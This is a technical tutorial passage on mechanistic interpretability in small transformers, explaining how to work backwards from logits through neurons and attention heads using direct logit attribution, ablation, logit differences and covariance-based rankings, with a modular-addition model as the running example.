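# Working backwards from logits to activations in small transformers: the method and its pitfalls

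## What a small transformer computes and why analysts start at its output

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and scores every symbol that could come next. The language models behind chatbots are transformers, often with dozens of layers. Training sets the numbers inside a network, but nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out, so a network can add perfectly without its builders knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover the procedure from the network's internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

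An analyst can work backwards from the model's output scores, called logits, to the internal parts that produced them, and then to the inputs that drove those parts. The method is easiest to follow in a model with one layer and one narrow task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained such a model in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and it serves well as a running example. Its prompts have the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the right answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible prompts, so an analyst can run them all and tabulate any quantity inside the model for every prompt, which is impossible with a language model.

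### The forward pass

The forward pass is the calculation that turns a prompt into logits. It begins with tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary; in the addition model each number is one token and so is the equals sign. Write the token at position $i$ as a row vector $t_i$, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. Activations are then row vectors throughout, and weight matrices multiply them on the right. (Both of the papers above use column vectors, so their products run in the opposite order.) The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one row per token, and $t_i W_E$ picks out the row for the token at hand. Adding a vector $p_i$ that depends only on the position gives

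$$x_i = t_i W_E + p_i .$$

This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the network keeps at each position. In the addition model, the vector is 128 numbers long. Every later part reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its output back in. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the stream at any point is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. It does no processing itself.

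Attention heads come next, and they alone move information from one position to another. The addition model has four. A head's work has two sides, which Elhage and colleagues show to be separable: how strongly the head draws on each position, and what it carries over from there. Only the last position matters for the answer, so call its starting vector $x_{\text{end}}$. The strengths for head $h$ are

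$$A^h_i = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(x_{\text{end}} W_Q^h)(x_i W_K^h)^T}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $x_{\text{end}} W_Q^h$ is the query, $x_i W_K^h$ is the key, $d_{\text{head}}$ is their length (32 in the addition model), and $i$ runs over the positions up to and including the last. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which makes the strengths positive and makes them sum to 1. As for the content, the head carries over $x_i W_{OV}^h$, where $W_{OV}^h = W_V^h W_O^h$ squeezes the 128 numbers down to 32 and expands them again. The usual description of attention stacks the heads' results side by side and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives an identical result as a plain sum, so the stream after attention is

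$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{end}} + \sum_h \sum_i A^h_i \, x_i W_{OV}^h .$$

The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on this vector alone. It consists of neurons, 512 of them in the addition model. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, its pre-activation. A nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the activation, and the neuron writes a fixed vector back to the stream in proportion to that. With $z$ for the pre-activations and $g$ for the activations,

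$$z = x_{\text{mid}} W_{in} + b_{in}, \qquad g = \text{ReLU}(z),$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Row $j$ of the matrix $W_{out}$ is the vector that neuron $j$ writes. Last comes the unembedding $W_U$, which turns the final stream into one logit per possible answer. The whole model is then one equation for the logit vector $\ell$:

$$\ell = \Big[\, x_{\text{mid}} + \text{ReLU}\big(x_{\text{mid}} W_{in} + b_{in}\big) W_{out} + b_{out} \Big] W_U ,$$

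with $x_{\text{mid}}$ as above. A final softmax converts logits to probabilities, $P(c) = e^{\ell_c} / \sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'}}$.

The analysis that follows depends heavily on which of these steps are linear. When a linear step is applied to a sum of vectors, its output is the sum of its outputs for each vector. Adding fixed offsets such as $p_i$ and $b_{in}$ does not prevent this decomposition, because the analyst can treat each offset as another term in the sum.

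| Step | Result in the addition model | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, $t_i W_E + p_i$ | 128 numbers per position | Yes |
| Attention strengths, $A^h_i$ | One number per head and position | No (a product of two streams, then softmax) |
| Content moved by heads, $\sum_i A^h_i x_i W_{OV}^h$ | 128 numbers per head | Yes, once the strengths are fixed |
| Pre-activations, $z$ | 512 numbers | Yes |
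| Activations, $g$ | 512 numbers | No (ReLU) |
| Neurons' output, $g W_{out} + b_{out}$ | 128 numbers | Yes |
| Unembedding to logits | 113 numbers | Yes |
| Probabilities | 113 numbers | No (softmax) |

Most language models also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, an operation called layer normalisation. Nanda and colleagues left it out, so the equation is exact for their model. For models that include it, the equation needs an extra factor that varies from prompt to prompt.

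### Why the output is the convenient end

Multiplying out the brackets shows what an analyst gains by starting at the logits:

$$\ell = x_{\text{end}} W_U \;+\; \sum_h \sum_i A^h_i \, x_i W_{OV}^h W_U \;+\; g\, W_{out} W_U \;+\; b_{out} W_U .$$

The logits are exactly the sum of separate terms, one for the last token's embedding, one for each attention head and one for each neuron. Splitting a logit into these terms is called direct logit attribution.

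Each entry of the logit vector $\ell$ also corresponds to a known token, whereas the entries of the residual stream have no such labels. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's 57th entry, for example, has no meaning of its own. Rotating the neuron activations would change the result, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Single neurons are therefore a sensible place to stop when working backwards, although Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that they often respond to several kinds of feature.

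The input tokens have labels too, but an embedding can hold material that the rest of the model hardly uses, and nothing at the input end shows which material that is. The addition model, for example, represents numbers as waves. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies of appreciable size in its embedding matrix, but the later parts of the model make significant use of only five. The matrix $W_{out} W_U$, at the output end, contains only those five.

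Each term in the sum above measures only a part's direct effect, meaning what the part adds to the logits by itself. Sharkey and colleagues warn that reading a vector through the unembedding cannot capture its indirect effect through later parts. In a one-layer model the heads come before the neurons, so a head whose own term is close to zero may still control every neuron that matters. The analyst therefore has to go further back than the first split.

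### The chain from logits to tokens

The analyst works back from logits to neuron activations, then to pre-activations, heads and tokens. The first step is to multiply $W_{out}$ by $W_U$ to get the neuron-to-logit matrix, which is 512 by 113 in the addition model. Row $j$ gives the amount that one unit of neuron $j$'s activation adds to each logit. The analyst combines this matrix with the activations to find the neurons that raise or lower the logit of interest, then looks for the inputs that push each of those neurons' pre-activations above zero. Since the pre-activation is a weighted sum of the residual stream, it splits into a share from each head, a share from the last token's embedding, and the bias. Head $h$'s share is $\sum_i A^h_i x_i W_{OV}^h W_{in}$. If we ignore position, the matrix $W_E W_{OV}^h W_{in}$, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, gives each token's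 contribution to each neuron's pre-activation when the head attends to that token alone. Finally, the analyst explains the attention strengths $A^h_i$, which depend on the tokens through the queries and keys.

The analyst can work out the linear links in this chain from the weights alone. At the two nonlinear links, ReLU and the attention softmax, the analyst generally has to run the model on many inputs and describe the resulting values with a simpler formula. The explanation is approximate from that point on, and most of the possible error comes from these formulas.

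This is top-down analysis, which starts from the output and works back towards the input, whereas bottom-up analysis starts from the input and the first weights and works forward. Other writers use these terms differently, but the difference in direction is what matters for this method. One researcher has tried both directions on the same small model, a one-layer transformer that subtracts two-digit numbers. The blog post *2 digit subtraction* (2023) starts with the attention patterns and ends with the logits, and describes the preceding post as having gone "back-to-front".

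### Ablation

In the multiplied-out equation, the last token's embedding and the heads also contribute to the logits directly, bypassing the neurons in the chain described above. Whether an analyst can ignore these direct contributions depends on the model, and analysts usually check by ablation. They replace a component's value during a run with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input, then measure how much worse the model performs.

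Nanda and colleagues did this to the connection that carries $x_{\text{mid}}$ past the neurons to the unembedding. They measured the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would cost about 4.7. The intact model's loss was $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$. Setting the connection to zero raised it to $9.12 \cdot 10^{-7}$ and setting it to its average raised it to $7.25 \cdot 10^{-7}$, with accuracy unchanged in both cases. In relative terms that is a threefold or fourfold increase, but the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.999999 on a typical prompt. They therefore dropped the connection and worked with

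$$\ell \approx g\, W_{out} W_U .$$

This is not justified in every model. In a language model, the direct route from the last token to the logits can carry information. Elhage and colleagues give the example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Two more of the addition paper's ablations show why the choice of replacement matters. Only the heads bring a and b to the last position, and setting them to zero raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than guessing. Setting $x_{\text{end}}$ to zero in the sum for $x_{\text{mid}}$ was nearly as bad, at 19.1, even though $x_{\text{end}}$ contains nothing about the numbers. The last token is always the equals sign, so $x_{\text{end}}$ is the same vector on every prompt. The model fails without it because it acts as a fixed offset to the pre-activations, and removing it shifts the point at which each neuron switches on. Because $x_{\text{end}}$ is constant,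 replacing it with its average would have changed nothing. A large loss under zero ablation can thus mean that the model depends on a part that carries no information about the input.

### What a finished account contains

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what its components do, and validating the descriptions. They say a description should preferably cover both what activates a component and what effects its activation has downstream. Working backwards gives the downstream half first, through the neuron-to-logit matrix. An analyst who stops there knows which neurons favour an answer but can't explain when they fire. Sharkey and colleagues also say that descriptions are hypotheses until someone tests them, and that researchers in the field have often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

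The addition paper is a good standard for judging other accounts. It states the full algorithm, from the embedding to the logits, precisely enough for a reader to program. For each stage, it reports how closely the proposed formula matches the model's actual values. It then replaces the real components with the formulas and measures the loss again. It also removes what the algorithm supposedly depends on, and performance collapses. The evidence comes from both the weights and the activations, so the argument is less likely to rest on a coincidence in one of them.

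Analysts should also state where their account is weak, so that readers know where to look first if it turns out to be wrong. *2 digit subtraction* reports about 85% confidence in its proposed algorithm and describes the part after the activation function as hand-wavy.

### Where the method came from

The idea of reading a transformer's internal activations in its output vocabulary dates from 2020, when a blogger called nostalgebraist published the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", published by Elhage and colleagues in December 2021, supplied most of the algebra above: the stream as a sum, heads as independent terms, and the expansion of the model into separate paths from tokens to logits. It dealt almost entirely with attention-only models, which have no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues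 said they had had much less success with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of the work.

The addition paper of January 2023 filled part of that gap, for one small network, by studying the product of $W_{out}$ and $W_U$ instead of either matrix alone. The subtraction posts came at the end of the same year. The earlier one, on how the model predicts whether the answer is positive or negative, labels its stages "Working Backwards" and goes from the logits to the neurons, then to the heads and tokens.

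In later work on large models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) accepts that multiplying the final residual stream by $W_U$ gives the next-token prediction, but objects to doing the same at earlier layers, because this method, the logit lens, assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. Its replacement, the Jacobian lens, multiplies the stream by another matrix before applying $W_U$. This matrix estimates how a small change at that layer shifts the final stream, averaged over a thousand prompts. The correction matters little in a one-layer model, because there is only one set of neurons between the heads and the unembedding, and an analyst can follow that step neuron by neuron.

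## Choosing the output to explain

Working backwards requires a starting point, and even a small model outputs many numbers. The addition model produces 113 logits at each of its three positions, or 339 per prompt. The analyst has to pick a position and reduce the logits there to one quantity. Both choices affect which heads and neurons later look important.

### The position

The logits at a position score the candidates for the next token, so the analyst uses the position just before the token to be explained. In the addition model, that is the equals sign. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a replication of Nanda and colleagues' analysis, drops the logits at the other two positions. The subtraction model predicts plus or minus at the equals sign, then the number at the next position. These are separate outputs to explain, and a neuron that matters for one may be useless for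 the other.

A language model's answer may span several tokens, as many country names do. *Beyond Patching* (2026) follows the usual practice of scoring only the first. This works when the candidate answers start with different tokens. If two answers share their first token, they also share its logit, so they have to be compared at the first token where they differ.

### Why one raw logit won't do

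The obvious quantity is the logit of the right token. The trouble is that its size means nothing by itself. Add a constant $k$ to every logit, and the probabilities stay as they were:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_c + k}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'} + k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{\ell_c}}{e^k \sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'}}} = P(c).$$

Softmax cancels any constant added to every logit, so logits of 20 and 18 give the same prediction as logits of 2 and 0. A head that adds 5 to every logit raises the correct answer's logit by 5 without changing the prediction. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that, because of this cancellation, training does not push the constant to have any systematic relation to the input.

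Explaining a raw logit can be badly misleading, as work on image classifiers shows. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a classifier so that it added the same amount to all its scores. The predictions did not change, but a heatmap computed from the scores to locate a soccer ball in a picture changed radically. The sign of a contribution can also mislead, because softmax depends only on differences among logits (*Beyond Softmax*, 2025). A head that adds 3 to the right token's logit and 5 to a rival's contributes positively to the right token's logit but favors the rival overall.

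(Some models squash their logits with a function such as $s\tanh(\ell/s)$ before the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) shows that a common shift made before the squashing does alter the predictions. The cancellation holds only for the numbers that enter the softmax.)

There are two standard repairs. One is to subtract the average logit. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) did this to the final weights of a classifier, so that a unit contributing equally to every class would get a score of zero. For a transformer with $n$ tokens in its vocabulary, the analyst replaces $W_U$ with $W_U P$, where

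$$P = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{1}$$

and $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of $n$ ones. The result is a centred logit, $\ell_c - \bar\ell$, which equals the average of the differences between token $c$ and every token in the vocabulary.

The other repair is to choose one rival and take the logit difference. With $r$ for the right token and $w$ for the wrong one,

$$\ell_r - \ell_w = \log P(r) - \log P(w) = \log\frac{P(r)}{P(w)},$$

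because the softmax denominator cancels. A difference of 2 means that the right token is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the wrong one. Like the centred logit, the difference is a linear function of the logits, so it splits among heads and neurons just as they do.

The best output to explain depends on the task. Addition modulo 113 has no natural rival to the right answer, so the centred logit suits it well. Other tasks do have a rival. The most studied is indirect object identification, where the prompt is something like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and the right continuation is "Mary", with "John" as the rival. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model produce a name but doesn't affect which name it produces. It would look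 important if we measured the raw logit for "Mary", but its effect cancels out in the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

### Parts that push wrong answers down

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, both with a logit of 2, so the right token has a probability of 0.50. If a neuron lowers the wrong token's logit to 0 and leaves the right token's logit unchanged, the right token's probability rises to $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.88$. The neuron contributes nothing to the right token's logit, so an analyst who decomposed only that logit would miss the neuron that caused the rise. The logit difference between the right and wrong tokens increases from 0 to 2, and decomposing it attributes the whole increase to the neuron.

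The logit difference between the right token and a chosen rival can still miss a change in the right token's probability if the change comes from a third token. Suppose the right token has a logit of 2, the rival has 0, and a third token that the analyst left out of the comparison has 2. If a neuron lowers the third token's logit to 0, the right token's probability rises from 0.47 to 0.79, but the difference between the right token and the rival stays at 2.

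| Quantity | Change when the only rival drops by 2 (two tokens) | Change when the left-out token drops by 2 (three tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right token | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference, right minus rival | +2 | 0 |
| Right logit minus average logit | +1 | +0.67 |
| Log-probability of the right token | +0.57 | +0.52 |
| Probability of the right token | +0.38 | +0.32 |

Centring seems to solve the problem here only because the vocabulary is tiny. Lowering one token's logit by 2 raises every other token's centred logit by $2/n$, where $n$ is the vocabulary size. This increase is 0.018 in the addition model and close to zero in a language model with tens of thousands of tokens.

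Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a model can make an answer more probable by raising its logit or by lowering the other leading logits, which they call inhibition, and that the two probably involve different mechanisms. Nanda has also posed the open problem of finding cases where direct logit attribution is highly misleading, and suggests looking at parts that mainly suppress wrong answers.

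One way round the blind spot is to widen the comparison. For a task in which the model must choose between singular and plural verbs, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes summing the logits of all the singular verbs and subtracting those of all the plural ones. The two sets should be equal in size, or the analyst should use averages, because otherwise a constant added to every logit no longer cancels. Another way is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution has moved from the original $P$ to a new $Q$:

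$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

It covers every token, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task and does not split into a sum over parts.

The logit difference can also err in the other direction, by making damage look like a repair. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. If a model starts out confident in the wrong answer, any damage that flattens its predictions will therefore raise the difference. They advise checking the two answers separately as well.

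### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

Log-probability registers every kind of suppression in the table, and training optimises it directly, since the loss is its negative. The reason not to start from it is its second term:

$$\log P(r) = \ell_r - \log \sum_{c} e^{\ell_c}.$$

The first term splits exactly among the model's parts, but the second mixes them all. The second term also makes the log-probability level off. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives the slope of the loss with respect to the logits as the predicted probabilities minus the target ones. A small increase in the right token's logit therefore raises its log-probability at a rate of $1 - P(r)$, which is close to zero once the model is sure of that token.

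The addition model is extremely sure, with a loss of $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$. For losses this small it helps to look at the log-odds,

$$\log\frac{P(r)}{1-P(r)} = \ell_r - \log\sum_{c \neq r} e^{\ell_c},$$

which is the right logit's lead over all its rivals together. It is about 15 for a prompt with that loss. Zeroing the path that bypasses the neurons multiplied the loss by 3.8, but if every prompt lost the same amount of lead, that amount was only $\log 3.8 \approx 1.3$ out of 15.

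Plain probability has the same weakness at both ends of its range. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending only on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda found a case at the bottom of the range, involving two heads that lower the right name's logit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They altered prompts so that the other name became the right answer, put back one head's original output at a time, and measured the effect on the original answer. Its probability on the altered prompts averaged 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that on average. One of the two heads lowered it by only 0.022, short of their detection threshold of 0.027, so they missed that head when they measured probability. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference.

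The choice of output can also change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda measured which token positions matter when the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, help to recall a fact about a named subject. The subject's last token mattered 4.33 times as much as its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference.

Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when the top answer changes. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports two cases in which ablating a circuit shrank the logit margin but left the top answer essentially unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several quantities, which takes little extra work, and trusting the logit difference most when they conflict. That seems right for working backwards, with the log-probability included to detect any suppression that the logit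 difference misses.

### Comparison prompts

A logit difference on a single prompt includes any preference the model has regardless of the prompt. For example, the model may favour "Mary" over "John" in all contexts. To remove this preference, analysts add a second prompt that differs in one respect. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses pairs of prompts with the same sentence frame, the same two names and the same token positions. Only the repeated name differs, which flips the right answer. The analyst then measures the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit on both prompts and subtracts one result from the other.

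Suppose a head contributes +3 to that difference when "Mary" is right and −2 when "John" is right. The head's response to the prompt is half the gap between these values, 2.5, and their average, 0.5, is a constant lean towards "Mary". If we had used only the first prompt, we would have attributed all 3 to the head's response.

Subtraction also hides parts of the model that the answer depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Parts that respond to the person show up, but parts that establish that the answer is a country cancel, although the model needs them on both prompts. What cancels depends on how the prompts differ. Suppose the original prompt mentions John, then Mary, then John again. Changing only the last name to Mary moves the answer from second place to first, so the comparison picks up parts that track either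 the answer's position or the name. Exchanging the two names throughout keeps the answer in second place, so parts that track position cancel.

### Plotting every input

If the task is small enough, the analyst can run every input instead of hand-picking prompts. For the addition model, Balcells arranges the values of a logit, an activation or an attention strength on all the prompts into a 113-by-113 grid, with $a$ along one side and $b$ along the other.

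The shapes are often easy to read, but only if the rows and columns are in numerical order. A quantity that depends on $a$ alone gives stripes parallel to one side, and one that depends on $a + b$ gives diagonals. An ideal grid for the answer 7 would be bright along two diagonals, where $a + b$ is 7 and where it is 120. In the subtraction model, the minus logit stays near 0 where $a$ is larger than $b$. Where $b$ is larger, the minus logit rises steadily with $b - a$, and the plus logit falls correspondingly. This pattern alone suggests that the model computes $b - a$ and replaces negative values with zero. Balcells's grids of neuron activations show waves, which suggests using Fourier coordinates.

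Grids also have limits on what they can contain. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, derive one that applies to any unit whose pre-activation is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, as a neuron's is in a one-layer model when the attention strengths are fixed. Then

$$z(a,b) + z(a',b') = z(a,b') + z(a',b).$$

If the neuron is active on both inputs on the left, at least one term on the right must be positive. A neuron that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single neuron of this kind can fire for exactly the pairs that sum to 5.

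A full grid makes it easy to subtract a quantity's average over all inputs, which separates the constant part from the part that varies. Balcells does this with the neuron activations. It differs from centring the logits, which subtracts the average over tokens and has no effect on the predictions. The average over inputs can affect them a great deal. In the subtraction model, zeroing the embeddings of both numbers leaves a plus logit of 18.6 and a minus logit of 6.21, so the model defaults to plus, which is correct for 50.5% of inputs. The explanation must therefore show how the numbers overcome a lead of 12.4 when the answer is negative.

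### When there are too many inputs

An analyst can often still list a useful subset of a language model's inputs. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit additions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On a grid of these additions, they plotted the activity of features, the units of a substitute network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Features that respond to the sum appeared as diagonal lines, and features that respond to remainders appeared as regular lattices. Such a grid completely describes what a feature does in two-digit addition, but it doesn't show what the same feature does in ordinary prose.

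When the inputs can't be plotted on a grid, analysts usually average over a sample of prompts, which can hide the mechanism. In the addition model, Balcells's grids show the heads' attention strengths rising and falling in waves. Averaged over all inputs, though, each head attends equally to $a$ and $b$ and ignores the equals sign, which looks like a fixed rule. Averaging can also cancel differences of opposite sign, so the logit difference has to be right minus wrong on each prompt. If the analyst always subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary", a perfect model may average close to zero over pairs of prompts with flipped answers.

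An average may also blend several mechanisms into one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each name prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or the second name mentioned. One head that copies the answer to the output was part of both groups, but the signals that steered it differed markedly between them. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits split by the wording of the sentence instead. In the much larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found both name orders in one cluster and passive sentences in another. An analyst can't know in advance which kinds of prompt are safe to pool, so it is worth looking at each prompt's values before averaging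 them.

Rare failures are the easiest to miss in an average. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counted 463 errors in 42,584 name prompts, about 1.1%, which is too few to move an average much. The count also compares only the two names, so a prompt counts as correct whenever the right name beats the wrong one, even if the model preferred a third word. To explain the errors, an analyst has to study those prompts separately.

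## Dividing the logits among heads and neurons

Once the analyst has chosen a quantity to explain, such as a logit difference, the next job is to divide it among the parts of the model. The multiplied-out equation for the addition model already does this for one layer. The same split works at any depth, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. At the last position the stream ends up as

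$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{end}} + \sum_{l,h} o^{l,h} + \sum_{l} g^{l} W_{out}^{l} + b ,$$

where $o^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $g^l$ holds the neuron activations of layer $l$, and $b$ collects the fixed offsets that the layers add. Write $u_c$ for the column of $W_U$ that belongs to token $c$. Then

$$\ell_c = x_{\text{end}}\, u_c + \sum_{l,h} o^{l,h} u_c + \sum_{l} g^{l} W_{out}^{l}\, u_c + b\, u_c .$$

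*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in the same row-vector notation. The analyst replaces $u_c$ with $u_r - u_w$ for a logit difference, or with $u_r$ minus the average column for a centred logit.

In a model with several layers, a head's output also feeds into the later layers. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as $a W_U + R(a) W_U$, where $a$ is the head's output and $R$ stands for all the later computation. Direct logit attribution credits only $a W_U$ to the head and credits $R(a) W_U$ to the later layers.

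### Heads by source token, MLP layers by neuron

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution splits further. Position $i$ supplies

$$A_i^{l,h}\, x_i^{l}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}\, u_c ,$$

with $x_i^l$ for the stream at position $i$ as layer $l$ receives it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this split to study how Pythia-2.8b, a mid-sized language model, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads got more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject (the Colosseum) as from the relation (being in a country). For others the ratio ran the other way, and a third group drew on both. A head of this mixed kind looks like one mechanism until the analyst splits it, when in fact it adds two amounts for two different reasons.

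Their results also show why it helps to look at the logits of tokens other than the right one. The subject heads raised facts about the subject whatever the prompt was about, so they raised "basketball" even when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan came from. The relation heads raised many countries, almost regardless of the subject. The right answer was a token that both kinds of head raised, so neither kind had to single it out.

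In a one-layer model, position $i$ holds only its own token's embedding and position vector, so the source position identifies the source token. In deeper models, earlier heads may have moved information between positions, which is why Chughtai and colleagues warn that the split can mislead in longer prompts.

MLP layers split by neuron. Neuron $j$ contributes its activation times one entry of the neuron-to-logit matrix:

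$$g_j \,(W_{out} W_U)_{jc} .$$

In the addition model, the matrix has 57,856 entries, few enough to plot. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer and 50,257 tokens, which makes about 154 million entries per layer. In that model, it is easier to multiply $W_{out}$ by the single column $u_r - u_w$, which gives one weight per neuron.

### Biases and the check on the sum

The terms should sum to the model's logit, to within rounding error. If they don't, the analyst may have left out a bias, taken activations from the wrong position or mishandled the final normalisation (discussed below).

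Biases are easy to leave out because they enter in several places. Many models add a bias $b_V$ to the content that a head carries. Since the head's attention strengths sum to 1, this bias adds the constant vector $b_V W_O$ to the stream no matter where the head attends. Each MLP layer adds its own $b_{out}$, and some models add a final bias to the logits. These offsets are the same on every prompt, so the analyst can combine them into a single term, which gives the model's default preference among tokens.

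The check works best on the raw logits of several tokens, because a missing term that adds the same amount to every logit would cancel in a logit difference. Passing the check shows only that nothing is missing. Any way of dividing the final stream into pieces gives the right total, even if the pieces are uninformative.

### Weights, activations and contributions

A neuron's contribution is its weight times its activation, so neither number alone shows how much the neuron matters. The table below gives invented numbers for five neurons on four prompts. The quantity to explain is the logit of one fixed token minus the logit of another, and a neuron's "weight" is the amount that one unit of its activation adds to this difference.

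| Neuron | Weight | Activation on each prompt | Contribution on each prompt | Mean contribution | Standard deviation | Share of the total's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 102% |
| B | 0.05 | 12, 8, 12, 8 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2% |
| C | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 2.5 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 5, 10, 5, 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 54% |
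| E | −2.5 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | −5, −10, −5, −10 | −7.5 | 2.5 | −54% |
| Total | | | 4.6, 4.4, 4.6, 10.4 | 6 | 2.5 | 100% |

Neuron A contributes nothing on three of the four prompts, although an analyst who looked only at the neuron-to-logit matrix would rank it first because it has the largest weight. Neuron B has the highest activations, but its weight is so small that it adds only about half a unit. Neuron C adds 4 on every prompt. This is most of the total on the first three, but a constant contribution can't explain why the fourth total is more than twice as high. Neurons D and E make the largest contributions, but they cancel exactly.

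### Choosing how to rank

The best ranking depends on the question. For explaining why the model gave a particular answer on a particular prompt, the best ranking is by the size of each contribution on that prompt. Neuron C ranks near the top on the first prompt, since the lead would shrink from 4.6 to 0.6 without it.

To explain how the answer depends on the input, rank by variation across inputs. Plain variances don't add up to the variance of the total when contributions rise and fall together. Covariances with the total do, so a better measure of neuron $j$'s share is

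$$\frac{\text{Cov}(c_j, \ell_r - \ell_w)}{\text{Var}(\ell_r - \ell_w)} ,$$

where $c_j$ is the neuron's contribution on each prompt and, in this example, $r$ and $w$ are the two fixed tokens. These are the shares in the table's last column. They can be negative or exceed 100%, but they always sum to 100%. Neuron C drops out, and the opposite signs for D and E warn the analyst that the two may offset each other.

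Removing a part is a suitable way to test whether the model needs it. Setting D to zero turns the total negative on three of the four prompts, which reverses the order of the two tokens. Setting both D and E to zero changes nothing. Setting C to zero lowers the total by 4 on every prompt, while setting it to its average leaves the total unchanged. In a one-layer model without normalisation, the analyst can work out these changes to the logits from the table of contributions, but actually removing the part is still useful for measuring loss or accuracy, because softmax is not linear. In a deeper model, the removal changes what later parts compute, so the analyst can no longer predict the result from the table.

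When a task has few enough inputs to run them all, the covariance share is the most useful ranking to start from. The analyst should then look at the contributions prompt by prompt, since a neuron that fires on one prompt in a thousand can have a tiny share and still determine the model's output on that prompt. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports that one attention layer in the language model Qwen2.5 has substantial early and late effects with opposite signs that nearly cancel, so an average would also understate that layer's contribution.

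### When the direct paths can be left out

Nanda and colleagues could drop the direct path from $x_{\text{mid}}$ to the logits in the addition model, but this doesn't work for every small model. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers without normalisation, five times each, and measured how much of the right token's logit came from attention and from the MLP layers. The MLP layers supplied 88–99% on modular addition. Attention supplied about 60% on another arithmetic task, add-7, in a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Keeping only the neurons in that model would lose more than half of the logit.

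A path's small share of a logit is not enough to justify dropping it, though. If the right token has a logit of 20 and its nearest rival has 19.5, a path that supplies 5% of the right token's logit adds 1, which is twice the margin. But if the path also adds 1 to the rival's logit, it doesn't affect their order. It is better to compute the direct contribution of the embedding and heads to the logit difference on every prompt and compare it with the margin. The analyst can drop this contribution if it is always small, or add it to the biases if it is large but constant.

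The final check is to replace only what these parts contribute directly to the unembedding, leave the neurons' input unchanged, and measure the loss again. Ablating the heads would also remove the neurons' information about the input, so the change in loss would include more than the heads' direct effect.

### The final normalisation

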